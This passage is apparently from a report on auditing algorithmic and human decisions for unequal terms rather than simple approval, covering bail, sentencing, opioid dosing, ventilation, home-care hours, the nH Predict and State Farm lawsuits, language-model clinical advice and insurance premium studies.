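| White women | Yes | 131 | 79.4% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Non-white men | No | 366 | 71.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
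| Non-white men | Yes | 368 | 70.1% | 14.4% | 15.5% |
| White men | No | 381 | 75.9% | 12.6% | 11.5% |
| White men | Yes | 376 | 73.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |

The PSA had little effect on decisions overall, but it may have widened the gap between women and men. Women received signature bonds more often than men, by 5.5 percentage points without the PSA and by 12 points with it. Imai and colleagues also found that the PSA widened the gap between women and men at the same estimated level of risk, defined by the smallest bail that would prevent misconduct. This was clearest when they measured risk by new violent crime. They describe the evidence as suggestive. Almost all the change among women occurred among non-white women, and there were so few of them that the change could easily be due to chance.

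The researchers tested for racial differences only among men, because the sample had too few women, and found that the PSA had no significant effect on these differences. But non-white men received signature bonds less often than white men whether or not the commissioner saw the PSA, and the trial tested only whether the PSA changed that gap. Among men who had to pay cash, roughly half of each group had bail above $1,000.

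In the researchers' fairness comparisons, the largest gap was always between a signature bond and cash bail of any amount. An auditor using a yes-or-no label for whether this court required cash would therefore have found that gap, but one using a label for whether it granted bail would not.

Three grades are still crude, since bail in the county went as high as $1 million. In a slightly larger sample of 2,262 hearings from the same year, Greiner and colleagues compared dollar amounts, counting signature bonds as zero. Average bail was $4,001 with the PSA and $5,609 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A single $1 million bail would add about $880 to the average of either group. They also found no significant effect on average bail by race or sex among people with the same recommendation, but because bail amounts varied so much, their test could have missed a large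 effect.

The final results, from all 30 months, show how terms can change when outcomes do not. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the decisions for people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest:

| | Signature bond | Cash up to $500 | Cash over $500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSA not shown | 58% | 19% | 23% |
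| PSA shown | 45% | 30% | 25% |

About one in eight of these people had to post a deposit because the commissioner saw the PSA. Yet across the whole trial, the PSA did not significantly change the number of days people spent in jail, their rates of new arrests and missed court dates, or any measure of racial fairness. An auditor who looked only at jail time would have missed the PSA's effect on deposits.

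Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if released on cash bail. The rest would behave the same way under either condition. The researchers are not certain of this estimate, but if it is right, a court would struggle to justify setting higher bail for one group as a way to prevent crime.

### Replacing the judge with a model

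*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the first-year data to examine what would happen if software made the decision alone. It treated the decision as a choice between cash bail and a signature bond, leaving out the amount and all other conditions. In cases where the commissioner did not see the PSA, the county's formula would have required cash from 36% of people, while the commissioner required it from 25%. The formula made more mistakes than the commissioner, particularly by requiring cash from people who would not have committed a crime if released without it.

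A large language model also did worse than the commissioner. That result dates from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. It concerns only whether to require cash, so it doesn't show whether a model would set different amounts for different groups.

### New York City's release rates

The most rigorous work on bail uses a yes-or-no label. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants before trial, an adverse impact ratio of 0.91, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

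To judge whether this kind of gap is fair, an auditor would want to compare people with the same potential for misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. But nobody can observe how people in jail would have behaved if released. Arnold and colleagues worked around this by using differences between judges. The city assigned judges by rotation, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released far more of them than others. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, separately for Black and white defendants. They then extended each trend to an imaginary judge who released everyone, which gave estimated misconduct rates of 34.6% for all white defendants and 43.6% for all Black defendants.

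They used this method to test an algorithm that they had built themselves to recommend release. It did not use race, and they set it to release 73% of defendants, the same share as the city's judges. By extending a second trend, they estimated the share of defendants who would both commit misconduct and get a recommendation for release. This was 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing by the misconduct rates gives the algorithm's treatment of people who would commit misconduct:

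- white defendants: 22.6 / 34.6 = 65% recommended for release
- Black defendants: 21.3 / 43.6 = 49% recommended for release

The algorithm recommended release for white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, averaged over people who would and would not commit misconduct. This difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the raw gap in its recommendations. The estimate relies on extrapolating beyond the most lenient real judges, but three methods of doing so gave similar answers. Because misconduct includes new arrests, uneven policing could also affect the comparison.

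The study's release variable has only two values, so defendants who left on a promise to return and the 14.4% who got out by posting bail both count as released. Combining them may matter little for the comparison by race, because released Black and white defendants had almost the same mix of release conditions. But that mix does not show how much each group paid.

The release variable also groups people whom the judge refused to release with people who could not afford their bail. If judges set higher bail for Black defendants, more of them would stay in jail and the gap in release rates would grow. Equal bail amounts would have the same effect if Black defendants had less money. The variable does not show which explanation is correct, and the two call for different remedies.

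### Sentencing: prison first, then length

Research on US federal sentencing already separates the yes-or-no decision from the terms. The U.S. Sentencing Commission studied more than 300,000 people sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. It looked first at whether the judge chose prison or probation, and then at the length of the prison term for those sent to prison.

With the two steps combined, Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than white men, and Hispanic men 11.2% longer, according to a summary from the National Criminal Justice Association. Hispanic women received sentences 27.8% longer than white women.

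The U.S. Sentencing Commission attributes the overall differences largely to the choice between prison and probation rather than to the length of prison terms. It found that Black men were 23.4% less likely than white men to get probation, and Hispanic men were 26.6% less likely. Black and Hispanic women were also less likely to get it than white women. An auditor who looked only at the yes-or-no decision would therefore catch most of the disparity here, but would have missed it in the New York and Texas mortgage data.

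Similar average prison terms for Black and white men do not prove that judges set terms fairly, because the comparison includes only men who were sent to prison. Suppose judges send Black men to prison for minor offences that would get white men probation. These men would probably receive short terms, which would lower the average for Black men. If Black men also received longer terms than white men for more serious offences, the two averages could still look similar.

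The first gap also looks larger when an audit compares probation rates than when it compares prison rates. Probation is rare in federal court. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Type for Sentenced Individuals* covers 66,662 cases from fiscal year 2025, of which 90.2% ended in prison only and 6.2% in probation only. Suppose 8% of white men get probation. If Black men are 23.4% less likely to get it, their rate is about 6%. The ratio of the two rates is 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. But if everyone else goes to prison, the prison rates are 92% for white men and about 94% for Black men, which look almost equal.

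### What the COMPAS records leave out

Courts in Florida and many other states have used COMPAS scores to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation into racial bias in these scores. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* that research on the fairness of such tools has grown significantly since then. Much of this research uses the Florida records ProPublica collected.

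Those records list each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history, charge, risk score, dates in jail and later arrests, but not the bail amount or the conditions of release. An auditor therefore cannot use them to compare these terms between groups. The jail dates are a poor substitute, because a defendant who left after two days may have signed a promise to return, paid $5,000 or gone home with a GPS monitor.

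The COMPAS records are also a poor guide to what judges decided. Imai and colleagues observe that most of the debate about COMPAS has concerned the accuracy and fairness of its scores, not their effect on judges. The yes-or-no label in these studies is usually a prediction of high or low risk rather than a decision to release or detain. Even Majumdar and colleagues, who use bail as an example of a decision with terms, tested their method only on lending data. To audit bail terms in Florida, a researcher would first have to get the bail orders from the courts and match them to the defendants in the COMPAS records.

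## Health care: dose, hours and duration of care

Health insurers pay for care by the pill, the hour and the day, so their records often contain the kind of detail that the COMPAS data lack. But an auditor loses that detail if she records each patient only as "treated" or "eligible", because someone who gets five hours of home care a week is recorded the same way as someone who gets 50.

Patients should often receive different amounts of care. A doctor may prescribe a lower dose to a patient whose kidneys clear a drug slowly, and a person who cannot get out of bed needs more help than one who can. An auditor therefore has to measure need, and convenient measures can mislead. Past health spending, for example, is low for people who needed care and never got it.

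### Similar access to opioids, different doses

A 2021 study by Morden and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* provides a clear example. They used 2016 and 2017 claims from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, for Black and white patients aged 18 to 64. Most people join Medicare at 65, and Better Care Playbook describes these younger patients as beneficiaries with disability. The main comparison covered 310 health systems that each treated substantial numbers of both groups.

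| | Black patients | White patients | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received any opioid in the year | 50.2% | 52.2% | 0.96 |
| Mean dose over the year | 5,190 MME | 8,082 MME | 0.64 |

Morphine milligram equivalents (MME) put different opioids on one scale. An auditor who checked only who received an opioid would calculate a ratio of 0.96 and miss that the average dose for Black patients was 36% lower. If the averages include patients who received no opioids, the dose gap among those who did is still about 33%.

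The gap also appeared within health systems, so it cannot be explained only by Black and white patients attending different systems, some of which may prescribe more freely. After adjustment for patient characteristics, white patients had the higher mean dose in 91% of the 310 systems, and in 75% of them it was at least 15% higher.

These figures do not show which group received the right dose. Black patients may have been left in pain, and Better Care Playbook notes that researchers have blamed prescribing gaps on myths about race and pain. White patients may have received too much. US health authorities were urging doctors at the time to prescribe fewer opioids, because higher doses carry a higher risk of addiction and overdose. Both could be true, and insurance claims cannot settle the matter because they record which drugs were prescribed but not how much pain patients were in. In lending,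 an auditor who finds that one group pays more can usually recommend the lower rate for everyone, but raising Black patients' opioid doses to the white average could harm them.

An annual total also combines daily dose with duration. A patient could reach 5,190 MME by taking about 14 a day all year or 52 a day for 100 days, so an auditor should separate dose from duration if the records allow it.

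Other studies of opioids show that equal access is common but not universal. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication* examined 77,748 pain-related visits to US doctors' offices between 1999 and 2019. Doctors prescribed an opioid to 15.6% of Black patients and 14.5% of white patients, not a significant difference. However, Rambachan and colleagues (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescriptions at Discharge*, found that Black patients were less likely than similar white patients to get opioids when they left hospital, and that they got a smaller supply, enough for 15.7 days instead of 17.8.

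Some terms concern convenience rather than quantity. Methadone, a treatment for opioid addiction, usually requires frequent trips to a clinic, where staff watch the patient take each dose. Patients whom the clinic allows to take doses home can skip many of these trips. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Take-Home Methadone Use for Medicare Beneficiaries* followed 9,172 people who were all on methadone in 2020, so an audit of access to treatment would have counted all of them as having access. Of the Black patients, 38.5% received take-home doses, compared with 41.5% of the white patients. The adjusted difference was larger, at 8.4 percentage points, so an auditor should not assume that adjustment will shrink a gap.

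### Oxygen readings and time on a ventilator

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin of a finger. It tends to read too high for dark-skinned patients, which can hide a dangerous shortage of oxygen. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied how this error affects invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe. They looked separately at whether intensive care patients went on a ventilator and how long they stayed on it the first time.

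A simple comparison of Black and white patients would not isolate the effect of the readings, because the groups may also differ in how ill they are. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated

effect = E[*Y* | Black] − E[*Y* | Black, with oxygen measurements as if white],

where E is an average and *Y* is either the chance of ventilation or its length. (The notation is simplified; both terms are adjusted for age, sex and earlier illness.) The second term imagines that a Black patient's oxygen measurements follow the pattern for white patients, while her other test results and the rest of her treatment stay as they were. The researchers applied this to 37,222 admissions in eICU, a database from hospitals across the United States, and 4,897 in MIMIC-IV, which comes from one hospital in Boston. Positive numbers mean more ventilation for Black patients.

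| Effect through oxygen measurements | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of going on a ventilator | −0.21 percentage points | −0.46 percentage points |
| Length of first ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

An audit of who was ventilated would have found almost no effect, but the effect on how long patients were ventilated was larger, particularly in Boston. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because doctors look at much more than the oximeter when they decide whether to start ventilation, but they also say the bias may work through something they did not measure.

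The extra hours reflect real differences in patients' oxygen as well as the device's error, because the oxygen measurements in the model include both the true level from a blood sample and the oximeter reading. The estimate also fails if some hidden factor affects both the oxygen measurements and the patient's other test results. Length of ventilation can be measured only for patients who went on a ventilator, which again raises the problem of selection at approval.

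It is also unclear whether more hours are good or bad for the patient. They could reflect late treatment and a longer recovery, or a family's wish to continue life support. The researchers note that the Boston result broadly fits earlier reports of racial differences in end-of-life care, but they do not claim to have found the cause.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of help at home to give disabled people on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. Previously, a state nurse visited each person, filled in an assessment and used her own judgement to set the hours. A nurse still did the assessment after the change, but the software used about 60 of the answers, on matters such as weight loss, fever and ventilator use, to sort the person into a category with a fixed number of hours.

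Colin Lecher described the effects in *The Verge* in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week, and the algorithm reduced this to 32. An audit of eligibility would have recorded her as eligible both before and after the change, although she had lost 43% of her care.

Some of the cuts came from mistakes. Lecher reported that the vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not properly account for diabetes, and that another error miscalculated hours for hundreds of people with cerebral palsy, giving most of them too few. An auditor could have found the second error by comparing the hours given to people with similar needs but different diagnoses, but not by checking who was eligible, because the error changed only the hours.

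The plaintiffs won on procedural grounds. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm on them. In 2018 a trial judge ruled the system invalid because the state had adopted it without proper public notice. The judge did not find that the algorithm discriminated by race, sex or any other sensitive attribute. The state switched to a different assessment method in 2019.

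### Days of care after hospital

Everyone agreed that the software in Arkansas set the hours, but the parties to a lawsuit over nH Predict disagree about whether that software sets anything. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that owns nH Predict, manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare. According to the complaint, as reported in ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patient records.

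UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists several terms in the output: an estimated length of stay in a nursing facility, the intensity of therapy, the support the patient will need at discharge and where similar patients went next.

The company denies using these estimates to refuse care. It says that care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, can approve further days, but that only a doctor can deny them, and does so without relying on nH Predict. But coordinators do use the tool to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs to stay. The estimate could therefore affect the length of a stay even if the company is right, because an earlier review gives the company an earlier chance to stop paying.

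The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) goes much further, accusing the company of using AI in place of medical professionals to deny elderly patients care they were owed. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. He writes that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is accurate, coordinators had a strong reason to treat the algorithm's projection as a limit.

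A yes-or-no label would miss how much of Carol Clemens's prescribed care was covered. According to the lawsuit, as InsuranceNewsNet reported in *Minnesota judge*, her doctor ordered rehabilitation until February 29, 2024, and UnitedHealth covered January 31 to February 15. Her case would count as an approval in an audit of admissions and as a denial in an audit of the later refusal. Counting how often coverage ends would be of little use, because coverage of every stay ends eventually and Medicare requires the facility to give the patient a notice when it does. To compare groups, an auditor would need the days covered, the days the doctor ordered and some measure of how well each patient had recovered.

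The tool's widely quoted 90% error rate is also an allegation. Potter explains that it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The rate is weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

The evidence that denials rose is stronger. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth began using the software and naviHealth's wider review service at the same time, so the software's effect on denials cannot be separated from the service's.

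No court has decided whether nH Predict determines coverage. The case against UnitedHealth began in November 2023, and in February 2025 a judge dismissed everything except two contract claims. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The order did not cover the tool's data, rules or source code, and an outside auditor would struggle to reproduce an estimate without them.

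UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the main allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class. Certification would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), magistrate judge Elkins gave them until December 31, 2026 to request it and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. Both dates may have changed, because the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) from September extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to the others. Humana, another large insurer, faces a suit in Kentucky, where *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) makes much the same allegations about nH Predict.

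An auditor might have reason to check whether the UnitedHealth tool treats one group worse than another. Living situation is one of the alleged inputs, and a model that predicts shorter stays for people with a spouse at home could give women and men different estimates. A win for the plaintiffs would not show unequal treatment, because the surviving claims do not require a comparison between groups.

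### Clinical advice from language models

With real patients, it is hard to tell bias from need. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by testing language models on matched cases, as in the lending studies. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) used 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic, with 32 versions of each. One version gave no social background, and the others placed the patient in one of 31 groups, defined by traits such as race, income, housing, sexual orientation and gender identity. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers about how urgently to see the patient, which tests to run, how to treat the patient and whether to assess mental health.

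The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI significantly more often for patients described as having a high income. For low- and middle-income patients with the same symptoms, they often suggested only basic tests or none. An audit that recorded only whether the model recommended any test would catch the cases where these patients got no test but miss those where they got a basic test instead of a scan, because both would count as a yes.

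For other groups, the models recommended more care than the case called for. They more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. An auditor who treated every recommendation as favourable would wrongly conclude that these groups were treated well.

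Some of the labels can matter medically. A doctor may reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer if the patient has nowhere to recover, so identical advice for every version would not always be ideal. It is harder to think of a medical reason why a richer patient should get an MRI for the same symptoms. The study tested advice on written cases, with no doctor to accept or overrule it, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. Its rates may not hold for current models, but an auditor can repeat the test on any new model.

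## Insurance: premiums, coverage and claims handling

An insurer sets terms both when it sells a policy and when the policyholder makes a claim. At the sale, it decides whether to accept the applicant and what premium, or price, to charge. The policy also has a coverage limit, the most the insurer will pay, and often a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. After a loss, the insurer decides how much to pay, how many documents to demand, how often to inspect the damage and how long to take.

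A yes-or-no audit can cover two of these decisions, whether the insurer accepts the applicant and whether it pays the claim. Suppose two homeowners each suffer $6,000 of storm damage. One has a $500 deductible and receives $5,500 within two weeks. The other has a $3,000 deductible, has to send in three repair estimates and receives $3,000 after five months. The audit would record both homeowners as accepted and paid.

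Customers can partly choose their limits and deductibles, and many take less cover to get a lower premium. If an insurer charges one group more for the same cover, members of that group may buy less, and the two groups could then pay similar premiums. An auditor therefore has to compare price and cover together, as with the size and interest rate of a loan.

### Why almost every driver gets accepted

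ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* (2017) points out that almost all US states require drivers to have car insurance. A driver refused by one insurer has to find another to keep driving legally, and many states have last-resort plans for people whom ordinary insurers turn away. An auditor of the whole market would therefore find few people of any race without an offer.

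ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* cites a 1997 Texas study in which standard insurers disproportionately rejected drivers in poor and minority communities, who then had to buy more expensive last-resort cover. An audit of approvals across the whole market would count these drivers as accepted, even though the rejections raised the price they paid. An audit of a single insurer might catch the rejections, but it would miss what the drivers paid elsewhere.

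A high quote can also have the same effect as a refusal. ProPublica interviewed Kelley Jenkins, a Chicago mother of three who gave up her $112-a-month policy after losing her office job. She later bought a bare-bones plan because she could not afford the prices well-known insurers quoted her.

### The same driver in different neighbourhoods

ProPublica and the magazine *Consumer Reports* analysed more than 100,000 premiums in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas to find out whether risk explained the higher premiums in minority neighbourhoods. They kept everything about the customer the same except her zip code, or postal area. She was a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and a clean driving record, who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry and bought a standard amount of liability cover, which pays for injuries and damage that the driver causes to others.

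The journalists measured each area's risk by dividing insurers' liability payouts by the number of insured cars. For each company, they fitted one curve relating premiums to risk in minority areas and another for other areas, and compared the two where risk was high.

| State | Companies charging over 10% more in minority areas of similar risk |
| --- | --- |
| Illinois | 33 of 34 |
| Texas | 9 of 18 |
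| California | 8 of 21 |

In Missouri, 21 of 25 companies had gaps that risk did not appear to justify. Outside Illinois, the gaps appeared only in the riskiest areas. The results were similar for 43 other types of customer.

In Chicago, for example, insurers paid out about $172 per car each year in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority neighbourhood, and $216 in largely white Lake View. Yet Geico, a large car insurer, quoted the same safe driver $409 a year in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

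Within Chicago, only eight companies had gaps above 10%. A 1972 state law requires each insurer to charge one price across the city for injury coverage but does not restrict the price of property damage coverage, which drivers must also buy. An auditor who checked only the injury premium would therefore find no gap.

Insurers and some regulators objected that the analysis measured risk badly. The California Department of Insurance argued that one company's losses in an area can differ greatly from the average for all companies. ProPublica replied that such differences were unlikely to produce higher prices for minority areas so consistently. It could also check one company directly, because Nationwide had disclosed its own losses in a California filing. Using those figures raised the gap at Nationwide's subsidiary Allied from 14% to 21%. This is good evidence about one company, but the others'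 losses remained secret. The curves also fitted many companies' prices poorly, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Car premiums by race in Washington

A regulator can demand data that journalists cannot get. The DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (2024) collected records from all 23 insurers that sold private car insurance in Washington between 2019 and 2021. It hired ORCAA, an algorithm auditing firm, to analyse policies covering one driver and one car. Insurers do not record race, so ORCAA used imputed demographics.

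The department's *Report on Market Conduct Examination* gives average premiums of $705 a year for white drivers, $722 for Asian and Pacific Islander drivers, $849 for Hispanic drivers and $1,031 for Black drivers. The $326 gap between Black and white drivers fell to $271 after adjustment for age, driving record, vehicle age, marital status, coverage limits and several other factors. Washington bans insurers from pricing by neighbourhood, so the mechanism that ProPublica studied cannot explain this gap.

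The department had also asked insurers which applicants they accepted. It did not analyse those decisions separately, reasoning that prices already reflect how insurers classify their customers. Quotes were more useful because they include people who never bought the policy. Only about 13% of the serious quotes led to a purchase, but the racial pattern was similar in those quotes and the rest. Selection at approval therefore probably does not explain the premium gap.

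The strongest argument for the insurers comes from the department's own figures on losses, which cover 237,595 of the policies:

| Estimated race | Average premium | Average loss | Losses per $1 of premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |

Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers, but their claims cost insurers 2.38 times as much. NAMIC, a trade association for insurers, responded that companies match rates to risk without considering race. It also said that the study's method was flawed and that, even so, its results did not support a finding of unfair discrimination.

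The department did not accept that this settled the matter. It said there was no evidence that Black and Hispanic drivers drove more dangerously, and suggested other reasons for the difference in losses. Wealthier drivers can pay for some damage themselves instead of claiming, are more likely to have off-street parking, and are likely to live in neighbourhoods with better roads. These differences could explain why other drivers have higher losses without driving worse, but the losses would still be real costs to an insurer. Whether this kind of risk justifies a higher price is a question of fairness that cannot be settled with loss figures.

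Claims also seem to explain little of how insurers set the next premium. Each claim raised the premium by about $30, and more than 80% of drivers in every group had no claims. Among drivers with the same previous premium and number of claims, Black drivers' next premium was still $35 higher than white drivers'. But the department had only three years of claims and could not follow drivers who changed insurers, so the insurers may have known more about their customers' histories.

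The rest of the gap probably comes from factors the department did not measure, such as credit scores and homeowner discounts. An insurance industry representative told Congress that studies link credit scores to hard braking and acceleration. The department replied that it would accept hard braking as a reason for a higher premium. But it said an insurer that uses a proxy for hard braking should have to weigh how much the proxy improves risk predictions against how closely it tracks race.

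The department set no limit on how large a gap could be, and it had approved the rates it was studying. In *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024), the Consumer Federation of America called for changes, noting that the District requires every driver to buy insurance.

The study also does not show whether one group has less coverage, because the $271 figure comes from comparing drivers with the same coverage limits. Washington's minimum policy pays up to $25,000 for one person's injuries, while a common alternative pays up to $100,000. A driver with the minimum policy who causes a $60,000 injury could owe the remaining $35,000 herself. An auditor would have to compare limits between groups as a separate term.

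### Colorado's tests for life insurance

ORCAA has also advised Colorado, which has gone further than Washington in drafting numerical limits. Colorado's 2021 law, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, bars unfair discrimination in any insurance practice, including through outside data and algorithms. In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance released *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. Life insurers that use external consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and home ownership, to decide whom to insure and at what price would have to test both acceptance and price.

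| Step | What the insurer would do | When it would have to go to step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Race | Estimate each applicant's race from name and location | |
| 2. Acceptance | Compare Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with white applicants | The gap is statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points |
| 3. Premium | Compare the premium per $1,000 of cover in the same way | The gap is statistically significant and the group's premium is at least 5% above the average for all policies |
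| 4. Cause | Find the external data that contribute to the gap, and fix the problem | |

"Statistically significant" here means a *p*-value below 0.05. In steps 2 and 3, the insurer may adjust for policy type, coverage amount, age, gender and tobacco use.

The acceptance test is stricter than the four-fifths rule for any insurer that accepts most applicants. If an insurer accepted 90% of white applicants and 85% of otherwise similar Black applicants, the ratio of 0.94 would pass the four-fifths rule, but the 5-point gap would send the insurer to step 4. The four-fifths rule is stricter only when the insurer accepts fewer than 25% of white applicants.

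An auditor can compare policies of different sizes by dividing each premium by the amount of cover. If the average premium is $2.00 per $1,000, a group reaches the threshold at $2.10. On a $500,000 policy, that is $1,050 a year instead of $1,000.

As worded, the premium test understates the gap between groups, because the average for all policies includes the group that pays more. Suppose white customers pay $2.00 per $1,000, Black customers pay $2.16, and each group holds half the policies. Black customers pay 8% more than white customers but only 3.8% more than the average of $2.08, so the insurer passes. The larger the group, the more an insurer could overcharge it without reaching the threshold.

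In step 4, the insurer fits one statistical model with all its ordinary inputs and a second that adds estimated race. If the weight on any piece of external data differs between the two models by any amount, that data counts as unfairly discriminatory under the draft. Adding a variable to a model nearly always changes the other weights a little, so almost any external data could fail this step. But the insurer would not have to fix a gap that came only from traditional inputs such as medical history or income.

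The draft also does not test how much coverage people get. It uses the coverage amount only as an adjustment, so an insurer could offer Black applicants $250,000 policies and similar white applicants $500,000 policies at the same price per $1,000, and pass both tests. The draft does not test claims either, although the 2021 law applies to claims management, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data*.

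Colorado has not put these tests into force. *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a life insurers' trade body presented its own version in June 2024. The regulation that does apply, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), governs how companies oversee their use of data and models and manage the risks.

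| Type of insurance | Governance rules | Numerical tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual life | In force since November 2023 | Drafted in 2023, not adopted |
| Private car | In force since October 2025 | Not adopted |
| Health benefit plans | In force since October 2025 | Not adopted |

Car and health insurers had until July 1, 2026 to comply with Colorado's governance rules, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm. The state reissued its guidance on testing on June 10, 2026. As ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains, insurers of all three types can omit the description of their numerical testing from their annual reports until the state adopts testing rules. An insurer can therefore comply with the regulation without telling the state whether its premiums differ by race.

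### Paperwork and delay in *Huskey v. State Farm*

Home insurance falls outside Colorado's regulation, but a lawsuit challenges how one home insurer handles claims. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners in Illinois, are suing State Farm, the largest US home insurer. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, from March 2023, alleges that State Farm uses software to sort claims by complexity and risk of fraud, then pays "low touch" claims almost at once and examines "high touch" claims more closely. The plaintiffs say the software disproportionately sends Black customers' claims for closer examination.

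Wynn's claim is unusually easy to compare with another customer's. In March 2022 a storm tore the roof covering off her townhouse and the three attached to it. She and a white neighbour, also insured by State Farm, claimed on the same day for similar damage. According to the complaint, State Farm asked Wynn for documents, estimates and inspections that it did not require from her neighbour, took about three months longer to process her claim, and covered less of her repairs. She estimates that she dealt with its employees at least 50 times. An audit that recorded only whether State Farm paid would find no difference between the two claims.

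Delay can itself be expensive. Huskey says leaks damaged her kitchen and two bathrooms while she waited for State Farm to deal with hail damage to her roof. State Farm granted her claim after nearly four months, but only for interior repairs. An audit of denials would miss her case, and it would also miss other customers, who may give up before they get a decision.

The plaintiffs also rely on a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states:

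| Customers' reports | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State Farm asked for extra material | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% |
| Payment within a month | 39% | 30% |

The gap in requests for extra material is the most convincing, since the complaint puts the odds of a chance result below 1%, but only below 10% for the gap in the number of interactions. The ratio for payment within a month is 0.77, which would fail the four-fifths rule, but this measure counts a five-week wait and an eight-month wait as the same.

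The survey is weak evidence about the cause. The complaint mentions no adjustment for the type or size of the damage, and a claim for a ruined roof reasonably takes longer to settle than one for a broken window. Customers also cannot see whether software or an employee chose to examine their claims more closely. State Farm could run a much better comparison with its own records.

In September 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, the judge dismissed a claim that State Farm had made housing "unavailable" but let a claim proceed under the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers discriminatory terms and services. She found the alleged link between State Farm's policy and the disparities plausible, which is a much lower standard than proof.

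In February 2024 another judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew yet whether the software existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". As in the nH Predict case, the plaintiffs had sued over a system they could not inspect. The judge told the parties to identify any such tools first and left State Farm's claims data for a second phase. The parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, and the court had not certified a class.

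## Employment: pay and other terms of the job

To fill a job, an employer screens the applications, often with software that scores or ranks them, then interviews some applicants and chooses one. The offer sets the terms of the job, including the person's title, duties, pay and hours, and whether she can work from home. Some terms, such as her shifts, keep changing after she starts.

Hiring audits usually cover only the steps up to the choice of whom to interview or hire. New York City's hiring audit law, for example, requires audits to include selection or scoring rates.

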